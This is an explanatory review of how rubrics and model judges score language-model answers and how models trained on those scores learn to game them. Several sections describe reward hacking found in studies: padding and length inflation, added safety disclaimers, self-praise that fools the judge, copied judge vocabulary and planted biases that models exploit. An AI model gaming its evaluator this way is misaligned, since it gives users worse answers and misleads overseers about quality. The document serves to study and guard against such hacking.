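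It is harder to check whether figures support a recommendation, and a wrong recommendation can still meet that criterion. If Briefing B cited only the figures that favour accepting ambulances, those figures would support its wrong recommendation. To prevent this, someone who knows the right decision has to write it into the rubric.

### Eight faults in real rubrics

Qi and colleagues based RIFT, their list of eight rubric faults, on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. The rubrics came from five collections, two written by people and three generated by language models. In the first of four rounds, three experts criticised each rubric in their own words. GPT-5.2 grouped the criticisms into possible faults, which the experts then revised and applied to more rubrics. The experts' annotations had an average kappa of 0.64, well above chance but clearly short of full agreement.

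*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives rules and examples for most of the eight faults. The examples in the table below are theirs, except the low-signal one.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A word such as "clear" has no stated standard | A study summary earns 10 points for being clear and detailed enough |
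| Non-atomic | One criterion combines several requirements, with no rule for partial credit | A summary earns 10 points for being clear, accurate, complete, concise and engaging |
| Ungrounded | The grader lacks the means to check a fact | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give the totals |
| Misaligned or rigid | A criterion rewards the wrong goal or makes a needless demand | A haiku about winter needs five academic citations |
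| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, but only tone, grammar and spelling earn points |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | An essay earns points for clear writing, for clarity of prose and for being easy to understand |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers meet the criteria equally well | A hospital briefing earns full marks for being relevant and polite |
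| Hackable | Padding is enough for a top score | A recommendation earns full marks for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |

The original briefing rubric has two of these faults. It is missing a criterion for sound advice, and it is hackable because a writer can earn full marks by filling in sections.

Subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded criteria tend to make graders disagree, but the other faults don't necessarily do so. For example, two people who look for a headed summary in Briefing B will both find it, and so will a judge. This may explain why Qi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between faults in a rubric and disagreement between judges and people. The correlation was 0.162, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in disagreement. A team that relies on disagreement to find bad rubrics will therefore miss many of them.

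The experts judged 13.3% of the generated rubrics hackable, and none of the human-written ones. Qi and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the faults automatically. For hackable rubrics, the models had an F1 score of zero, on a measure that is high only when a classifier finds most of the faulty rubrics and raises few false alarms.

That zero is weak evidence, because only four of about 50 test rubrics were hackable. A classifier that flagged five rubrics as hackable and was right about two would have scored 0.44, the figure an appendix to the paper gives for the same fault.

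In one of the misses, a user wants to save contacts from a JSON file to a database. The rubric rewards a structured explanation with detailed steps that beginners can follow, but it doesn't require the code to work. Human experts labelled the rubric hackable. The model did not, because the rubric contained no obvious target for padding, such as a minimum number of bullet points.

The researchers then told the model to imagine someone trying to game the rubric. The model described a long, tidy tutorial with subtly broken code, and changed its verdict on the rubric. One case doesn't establish how often this prompt works, or how many sound rubrics it would lead the model to reject, but a rubric's author can try it with little effort.

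Aich and colleagues dropped low signal from the list, split "misaligned or rigid" in two, and added miscalibrated weighting, the fault that remained in the briefing rubric after its repair. They measure this fault by calculating the largest share of the score an answer can keep if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. If sound advice is worth 3 of 13 points, that share is 0.77. The share averaged 0.95 across 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks.

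They also found that 10 of the 48 rubrics they could rank gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, five expert characters played by GPT-5.5 decided what was essential, so the result shows that a model disagreed about importance with the people who wrote the rubrics. Those people may have had good reasons for their weights.

Reading the criteria is not enough to detect bad weighting. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to minor ones and left the wording alone, 16 of their 17 measures of rubric quality showed no significant change. Faults in the wording are also hard for a model to identify. The researchers planted one of the other eight faults in each of 480 rubrics, added 60 sound ones, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier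 using the 17 measures identified 75% of the planted faults, but it compared each damaged rubric with its original, which someone writing a new rubric doesn't have.

### Rubrics written by models

Since expert rubrics are expensive, developers often have a model write them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, and chose many pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. People then wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the answers. Each model judge had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote, and with the human-written one.

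GPT-5.1 picked the preferred answer in 51.5% of pairs with no rubric, 54.6% with its own rubric and 82.9% with the human rubric. Across seven judges, human rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, though a rubric is most useful for such pairs.

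In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rejects an answer that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3% and calculates a total. Like the original briefing rubric, it rewards an answer for looking complete.

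Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. An unmatched criterion is not necessarily bad, because the human rubrics were deliberately short. But generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 generated rubrics per task to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per task, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

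*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) seems to contradict this. On most of its datasets, more than 80% of the criteria that models wrote corresponded to human ones. But those human criteria were general qualities, such as coherence and fluency, that apply to almost any text. The match was worse for summaries of biomedical papers, where the criteria depend on specialist knowledge. Together, the two studies suggest that models can identify the general qualities of good writing but often miss what a particular task requires.

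General criteria are also less useful for telling answers apart. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) gave judges medical answers written by physicians and deliberately poor answers to the same questions. With broad criteria, judges often passed both answers, resulting in a tie, which is the low-signal fault in RIFT. Criteria that physicians wrote for the specific question separated the answers better. A model also wrote better rubrics when shown the physicians' rubrics for similar questions, so a small collection of expert rubrics can help with questions it doesn't cover.

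Even with human rubrics, the judges in *RubricBench* reached only about 85%. Part of the remaining error came from judges that treated requirements as negotiable. One rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, but still chose that answer for its better explanation. Here the compensation happened in the judge's reasoning instead of in the formula. This is a good reason to have a program apply pass conditions to the separate verdicts, rather than rely on a judge to enforce them when it picks a winner.

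### Splitting a rubric into small items

The usual advice for a vague rubric is to split it into small yes-or-no items. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built from real Brazilian chats, argues that a verdict on one narrow point is easier to obtain than a single number that combines many qualities, and that such a verdict shows where the score came from.

There is some evidence that simpler verdicts are more reliable. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared automated judges' verdicts with people's on criteria for research reports. Agreement, measured by F1 averaged over the possible verdicts, was between 0.72 and 0.76 when each criterion was either met or unmet, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when graders could also give partial credit. Part of that difference arises because two options are easier to agree on than three.

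Scores for each criterion can also show problems that the total hides. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examined a Korean writing rubric on which essays by language models beat students' essays by 18.35 points. Two criteria about form accounted for 44.7% of the gap. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the readers' scores was 0.82 for the total but only 0.23 for natural Korean phrasing. Someone who saw only the total might have concluded that readers agreed the models wrote better Korean.

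Adding up small items doesn't necessarily give a more accurate score. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting a judge across four expert-graded benchmarks and five models. In the simplest, the judge received the whole rubric in one prompt and gave one score. In the second, it marked a list of items separately, and in the third, the rubric was turned into weighted criteria and sub-criteria. In the last two, a model either rewrote the rubric or optimised the prompt.

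The single rubric did best overall. These are the results for GPT-4.1, where each figure is the average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale, so lower is better:

| Benchmark | How the rubric was split | Single rubric | Split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | weighted sub-criteria | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| Responses to harmful requests | weighted sub-criteria | 0.098 | 0.235 |
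| Biology answers | list of items | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| Ordering DNA online | list of items | 0.038 | 0.086 |

Dev and colleagues tested each method of splitting the rubric on only two of the four benchmarks. The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single rubric with weaker judges, not with split rubrics. Splitting also helped some models. On the biology answers, a list of items reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, and it also did better for the two smallest GPT models. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once. All five models they tested are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

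The experts gave each school essay one overall grade, so a judge that also gives one overall grade does the same task. A judge that scores weighted sub-criteria has to reconstruct that grade from parts, and Dev and colleagues tuned the weights on artificial examples. Their result is good evidence against splitting a rubric when the aim is to reproduce an expert's overall impression, but weaker evidence against a checklist of specific facts that a legal memo must contain.

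Other comparisons are also mixed. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had LLM judges decide whether reference material supported an answer. A single overall verdict was more accurate than checking the answer piece by piece on two datasets, by 7 to 15.5 percentage points on one and 2 to 7 points on the other. On a third, checking the pieces was at least as good, mainly because it caught more unsupported answers. It may have been less accurate on the first two because checking only what an answer contains can miss what it leaves out.

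The rule for combining verdicts can also spoil the result. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) used a strict rule under which one disagreement on a sub-criterion could change how two answers compared. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.536 with an overall rubric and 0.167 with one split into sub-criteria. The individual verdicts may have been no worse with the split rubric.

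Splitting a rubric also raises the question of whether to mark the items together or one at a time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared the two on medical conversations from HealthBench. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but every verdict matched on only 36% of answers. This is roughly what one would expect from long rubrics. If nine criteria each match 88.7% of the time, independently, all nine match about 34% of the time.

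The models gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same evaluation, so these changes are not random. For example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for factual support when it marked that criterion alone. When it marked comprehension and readability as well, factual support fell to 2 and comprehension rose from 3 to 4. Verdicts changed more with longer lists of criteria. On scientific questions marked from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's verdicts moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

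Marking each item alone prevents this interference, but it doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it marked items alone (83.0%) than when it marked them together (81.5%). The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed less often when it marked items alone (72.9% against 77.3%), perhaps because related criteria provide useful context. Training Qwen3-8B to give the same verdicts both ways raised its consistency on HealthBench from 81.9% to 87.4%, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 when marking items together fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. The three other models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more after training. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, so higher agreement with it doesn't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts.

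Clearer wording has a similar limit. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) split rubrics into small items and rewrote the clauses that five judges disagreed on. The judges then agreed more with one another, but not more with people. The briefing rubric would gain even less from this, because its five criteria are already short and clear.

Medical educators ran into the same problem with human graders. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared three ways of scoring 144 performances in an emergency care course. Scores on a detailed checklist correlated only 0.19 with ratings of overall performance, while scores on a nine-item scale of broader competencies correlated 0.85. A halo effect may have inflated the 0.85, since the competency scale and the overall rating both rely on the assessor's general impression. But the checklist was also the least reliable of the three, although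 educators had expected specific items to make assessors agree more.

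## What happens when a model is trained to raise its rubric score

A faulty judge or rubric can give Briefing B too high a score. If developers then train a model on that score, the model learns to write more briefings like B.

### How a score becomes a reward

Most of the experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores each one against the rubric. A program then compares each score with the rest of the group:

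$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the rubric score of answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with a positive advantage and less likely to write answers like those with a negative one.

Only differences within the group matter. If a judge adds 0.1 to every score, $R_i$ and $\mu$ rise equally and the extra cancels out.

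A bonus for headings does not cancel out in training, and even a tiny one can have a large effect when answers otherwise score about the same. Suppose a model writes 16 briefings that all deserve 0.60, but the judge gives 0.62 to the eight with headings. The mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the briefings with headings an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A bonus of 0.10 would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the bonus.

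Real differences in quality dilute the bonus for headings on any one prompt. But the bonus applies on every prompt, while the content of a good answer changes from one prompt to the next. *Rubric Dropout* points out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur in many rubrics, so a model that learns one easy way to meet them is rewarded repeatedly.

Small changes in the same direction add up. Suppose 5% of a model's briefings have headings, and each training step multiplies the odds of headings by 1.02. After 300 steps, the odds are 380 times as high, and 95% of the briefings have headings. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which slows the shift.

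### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the stage at which the training score still rises but the true quality falls. Researchers measured it with learned reward models before they studied it with rubrics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised language models against those, and scored the results with the gold-standard model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the language model's distance from its starting point, and then declined.

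Not every imperfect score produces this curve. It depends on whether the model can find answers that the judge overrates, and whether those answers are easier to produce than good ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that optimisation favours cases where the judge's score doesn't reflect how well the task was done, because the score is easiest to raise there. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example without any retraining. An automated search for better prompts found one that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

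Training a model to raise its rubric score can make it much less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points during training. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on four. They also grew by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon.

### False credit from a weak judge

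Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's errors from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained it twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the model's answers to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics, without influencing the training.

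They then looked at the criteria for which the training judge had begun to give credit since the last check, and asked how much of that new credit was false. They call this the exploitation rate:

$$E = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, worth 5, 4, 2 and 1 points. All three panel members reject the 4-point criterion, and two of them reject the 2-point one. The exploitation rate counts only criteria that all three reject, so it is 4/12, or 33%. A majority vote would raise it to 6/12, or 50%, so requiring unanimity keeps the estimate low.

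With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models two and four times as large, trained with the weak judge on the medical prompts, showed about as steep a rise.

The rise in false credit as a share of new credit is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes random errors will give some false new credit even if the model never changes. That share can also rise because real improvements become rarer. But the two sets of scores indicate that training with the weak judge improved the model at first, and that the judge's scores kept rising after the improvement stopped. The panel's score in medicine went from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's scores rose until the end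 of training.

The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined why the judges gave false credit. GPT-5.4 described the error in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply them to the hospital briefings:

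| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a recommendation and how long it should last; the briefing gives no duration |
| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that crowding delays treatment; the briefing says only that the department is full |
| Credit for being on the right topic | 29.4% | The criterion asks how diversion affects nearby hospitals; the briefing merely mentions them |

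The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help with any judge, but it would not reduce the other two errors.

The panel consists of models, so it can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on other answers and rubrics. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel's unanimous rejections scored about 80 against the experts' verdicts. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which supports calling it the weaker judge. But the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also scored about 80, as high as the panel's members, so when the panel rejects credit that this judge gave, it is unclear which of them a human expert would agree with.

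### Better rubric scores, worse answers

The strong judge solved most of the first problem, but the rubrics caused another. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it rated the answers without them.

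Without the rubrics, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five general qualities and overall:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model wrote answers nearly three times as long and improved only in completeness. All three panel members found this pattern separately. Judges' usual bias toward longer answers is unlikely to explain it, since these judges preferred the shorter ones.

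The panel's instructions may have contributed to its preference for the untrained model, though. The panel was told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Conciseness was also one of the five qualities. A patient would probably agree with these priorities, but they directed the panel's attention to the faults that training had made worse. With less pointed instructions, the panel might have preferred the untrained model by a smaller margin.

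The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly rewarded responses for what they included. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

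The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add such a line to almost any answer, regardless of the details of the case. Writing a rubric that guards against every false or irrelevant statement a model might make is harder, because the rubric's author would have to foresee each one.

This evidence is correlational. When the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, but the number of errors still matters because a patient may act on any one of them.

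Showing that the balance of criteria causes the problem would require training models on rubrics that differ only in that balance. Mahmoud and colleagues did not do this, and they ran each training condition only once. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. But they tested the same trained model on different questions, so the smaller fall doesn't show that training on more balanced rubrics would help.

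### Knowing when to stop

If quality peaks partway through training, developers could stop there, but the training score doesn't show where the peak is. They could find it by running three judges at every check, but that is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge.

They first give the model the rubric and have it write answers with the criteria in view. Then they measure how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

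$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is an answer written with the rubric $C$ in view, $x$ is the prompt, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). If $\ell$ is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

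Answers written with the rubric in view are a useful target because the panel scores them much higher. Even before training, the medical model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score it ever reached without it.

In each of the four training runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't help identify an earlier stopping point. In the three medical runs with models of different sizes, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% on the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the training score's peak. Using the gap to decide when to stop therefore had a small benefit.

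The gap measures how closely the model follows the rubric's criteria, not whether the criteria are good, so it cannot be used to detect a bad rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel rated the resulting medical answers worse when judging them without the rubric.

### Planting a bias to see when a model finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding one on purpose. In their test environment, CHERRL, the training reward is

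$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. An answer that deserves 0.4 but praises itself might therefore earn 0.9. Because the researchers record both scores, they can see when the model starts to collect the bonus without improving its answers. The ordinary judge has biases of its own, so "clean" means only that nobody has added one.

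Researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks, with bonuses for particular words, self-praise, blessing phrases and a rigid format. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. The two exceptions were blessing phrases in the instruction-following tasks and the rigid format in the medical tasks, which the model probably produced too rarely for training to reinforce them.

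Wang and colleagues then asked why the model found some biases much sooner than others. For the first 60 training steps, they divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
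| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

On both tasks, the more often a feature accompanied good answers, the sooner the model exploited it. This is probably because training reinforces the feature along with the good answers, so the model soon produces it often enough to receive the bonus. There were only six runs, but the pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Length and headings often accompany good answers, so models may learn to exploit them early.

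Models usually exploited a bias quickly once they had found it. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

The planted biases also hurt the models' performance. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, training lowered the score to 36.1. With bonuses for particular words and blessing phrases, training raised it, but only to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a model as judge, some of the affected models' scores barely fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that its judge rewarded the same tricks.

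They also built an AI agent that searches the training records for the start of reward hacking, without seeing the separate scores. It compares early answers with late ones and tests what has changed. The best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, perhaps because a line of self-praise looks harmless until it appears in every answer.

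### Stronger judges

The obvious remedy is a stronger judge, which also limited the loss of overall quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Across their four runs, overall ratings made without the rubric fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

Using a stronger judge is expensive because it must mark every answer at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* reports that its stronger judge costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, the judge its experiments use for training. Rewriting a cheap judge's instructions costs much less but may achieve little. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, four rounds of such changes, including stricter score definitions and step-by-step checks, failed to fix a judge of computer code.

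### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the cheap judge and changes which criteria count. At each training step, a program ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria for a prompt and calculates the reward from the rest. All the answers in a group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time, while a good answer scores well whichever criteria remain. The judge marks the whole rubric anyway, so dropping some criteria adds no judge calls.

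The experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them every 20 steps on questions from outside the training set, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, every late answer ran to the maximum permitted length. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, in per cent:

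| Criteria ignored | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were ignored, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a better model (67.5%) than using dropout and continuing to train (57.4%). Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when the peak has passed. Ignoring 60% of the criteria made the medical score late in training slightly worse than it was without dropout, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

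Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored together only 12.5% of the time. A variant, Block Dropout, drops criteria with similar wording as a group, and it raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all of these comparisons rest on one training run per setting. Dropout also can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

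### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding missing criteria before training starts. One model tries to write an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task. A judge checks that the answer passes the rubric, and another model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that it fails the task. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the change. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

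In one example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check. The method automates the exercise that exposed the hackable coding rubric in the RIFT experiments.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacking model only described possible faults without writing a full answer, accuracy was 71.7%. A concrete bad answer lets the other models check whether the fault is real.

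The researchers also trained three small models on the repaired rubrics, and these rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. With Qwen2.5-7B, a rival method won slightly more comparisons in the raw results (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor led after a correction for length (33.6% against 31.9%). This suggests that RubricArmor's gains depended less on long answers than the rival's did. The evidence on reward hacking is indirect, because the researchers did not track whether training scores and independent scores diverged.

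Repairing each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, done once before training. If the checking model wrongly marks a good answer as failing the task, the repair may add a criterion that penalises good answers throughout training.

### Revising the rubric during training

Nobody can foresee every trick, so other methods add criteria as the model changes. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. A separate model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into new criteria. One trick they hope to catch is self-praise, where an answer contains a claim such as "the following advice is the most relevant" and the judge scores the answer as if the claim were true.

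They also show why missing criteria matter. If the judge marks the existing criteria correctly, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le s \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

where $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ are the changes that training would make to the model under the complete rubric and the actual one, and $s$ depends on how sensitive the model's output is to such changes. The more weight the missing criteria deserve, the further training can go in the wrong direction. This is an upper limit, so the actual error may be much smaller. In their experiments, adding criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric, at the price of extra model calls at every step.

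In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a similar method to train a research agent, and explicitly look for new faults to penalise. For example, a model can raise its citation score by copying its sources word for word, and a new negative criterion can deduct points for this. To limit the number of criteria, they keep only those on which the current answers differ most. Training raised the agent's scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points on four benchmarks, but these gains don't show how much the negative criteria contributed.

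Focusing on the criteria that best separate the current answers can make results worse. *Rubric Dropout* tested giving these criteria more weight in a fixed rubric, and the medical score late in training was 1.2 points lower than with ordinary training. This may be because answers differ most on the criteria that the model is just learning to game. Shao and colleagues keep adding new criteria, including penalties for the tricks they find, which may protect their method from this problem.

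Revision can also improve rubrics that experts wrote. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a model scored 38.9 on HealthBench after training with fixed rubrics written by a model, 41.8 with fixed expert rubrics, and 44.6 with expert rubrics that were revised during training. The revisions have to be based on the model's current answers, though. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that a rubric-writing model improved when it learned from the latest answers, but could get worse when it kept learning from old ones.

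A changing rubric makes the training score harder to interpret, because a 0.7 in week one and a 0.7 in week two may be based on different criteria. Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured progress on a separate set of questions with fixed, human-written rubrics.

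## Measuring agreement between reviewers, and what agreement leaves open

Fixed questions and a fixed rubric make scores from different weeks comparable, but another reviewer might still score the same answers differently. Researchers check this with an agreement study, in which several reviewers (people or models) score the same answers and a statistic summarises how well their scores match.

### Designing an agreement study

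Reviewers have to score independently. If two doctors discuss a hospital briefing before scoring it, their scores may match even when the rubric is too vague for anyone else to apply. The same can happen when a judge sees another reviewer's score. It also helps to give each reviewer the answers in a different order and to hide which system wrote each one, because a well-known name can shift everyone's scores in the same direction.

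The answers used to measure agreement should resemble those the rubric will later score. Almost any two reviewers can tell an excellent briefing from gibberish, so a sample with many of each will show more agreement than the same reviewers would reach on briefings from five good models. If 2% of answers contain a dangerous error, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, too few to show whether reviewers agree on such errors. Researchers can add more answers with dangerous errors, as long as they report those results separately.

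Two reviewers can give the same total score while disagreeing on most of the criteria. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and one reviewer passes only the first three while another passes only the last three. Both totals are 0.6, but the reviewers agree on just one criterion. Comparing verdicts on each criterion also shows which kinds of criteria reviewers disagree on most. The two judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared on research reports gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

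A model judge needs to be tested both by repeating the same prompt, which shows how much its verdicts vary by chance, and by rewording the instructions, which shows how much they depend on one phrasing. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns against substituting repeated runs for rewording, because a developer settles on one phrasing and every later score depends on it. Three phrasings are too few to estimate the effect of phrasing precisely. Repeated runs also require a fresh answer each time, because the judge will look perfectly consistent if the software returns a stored reply.

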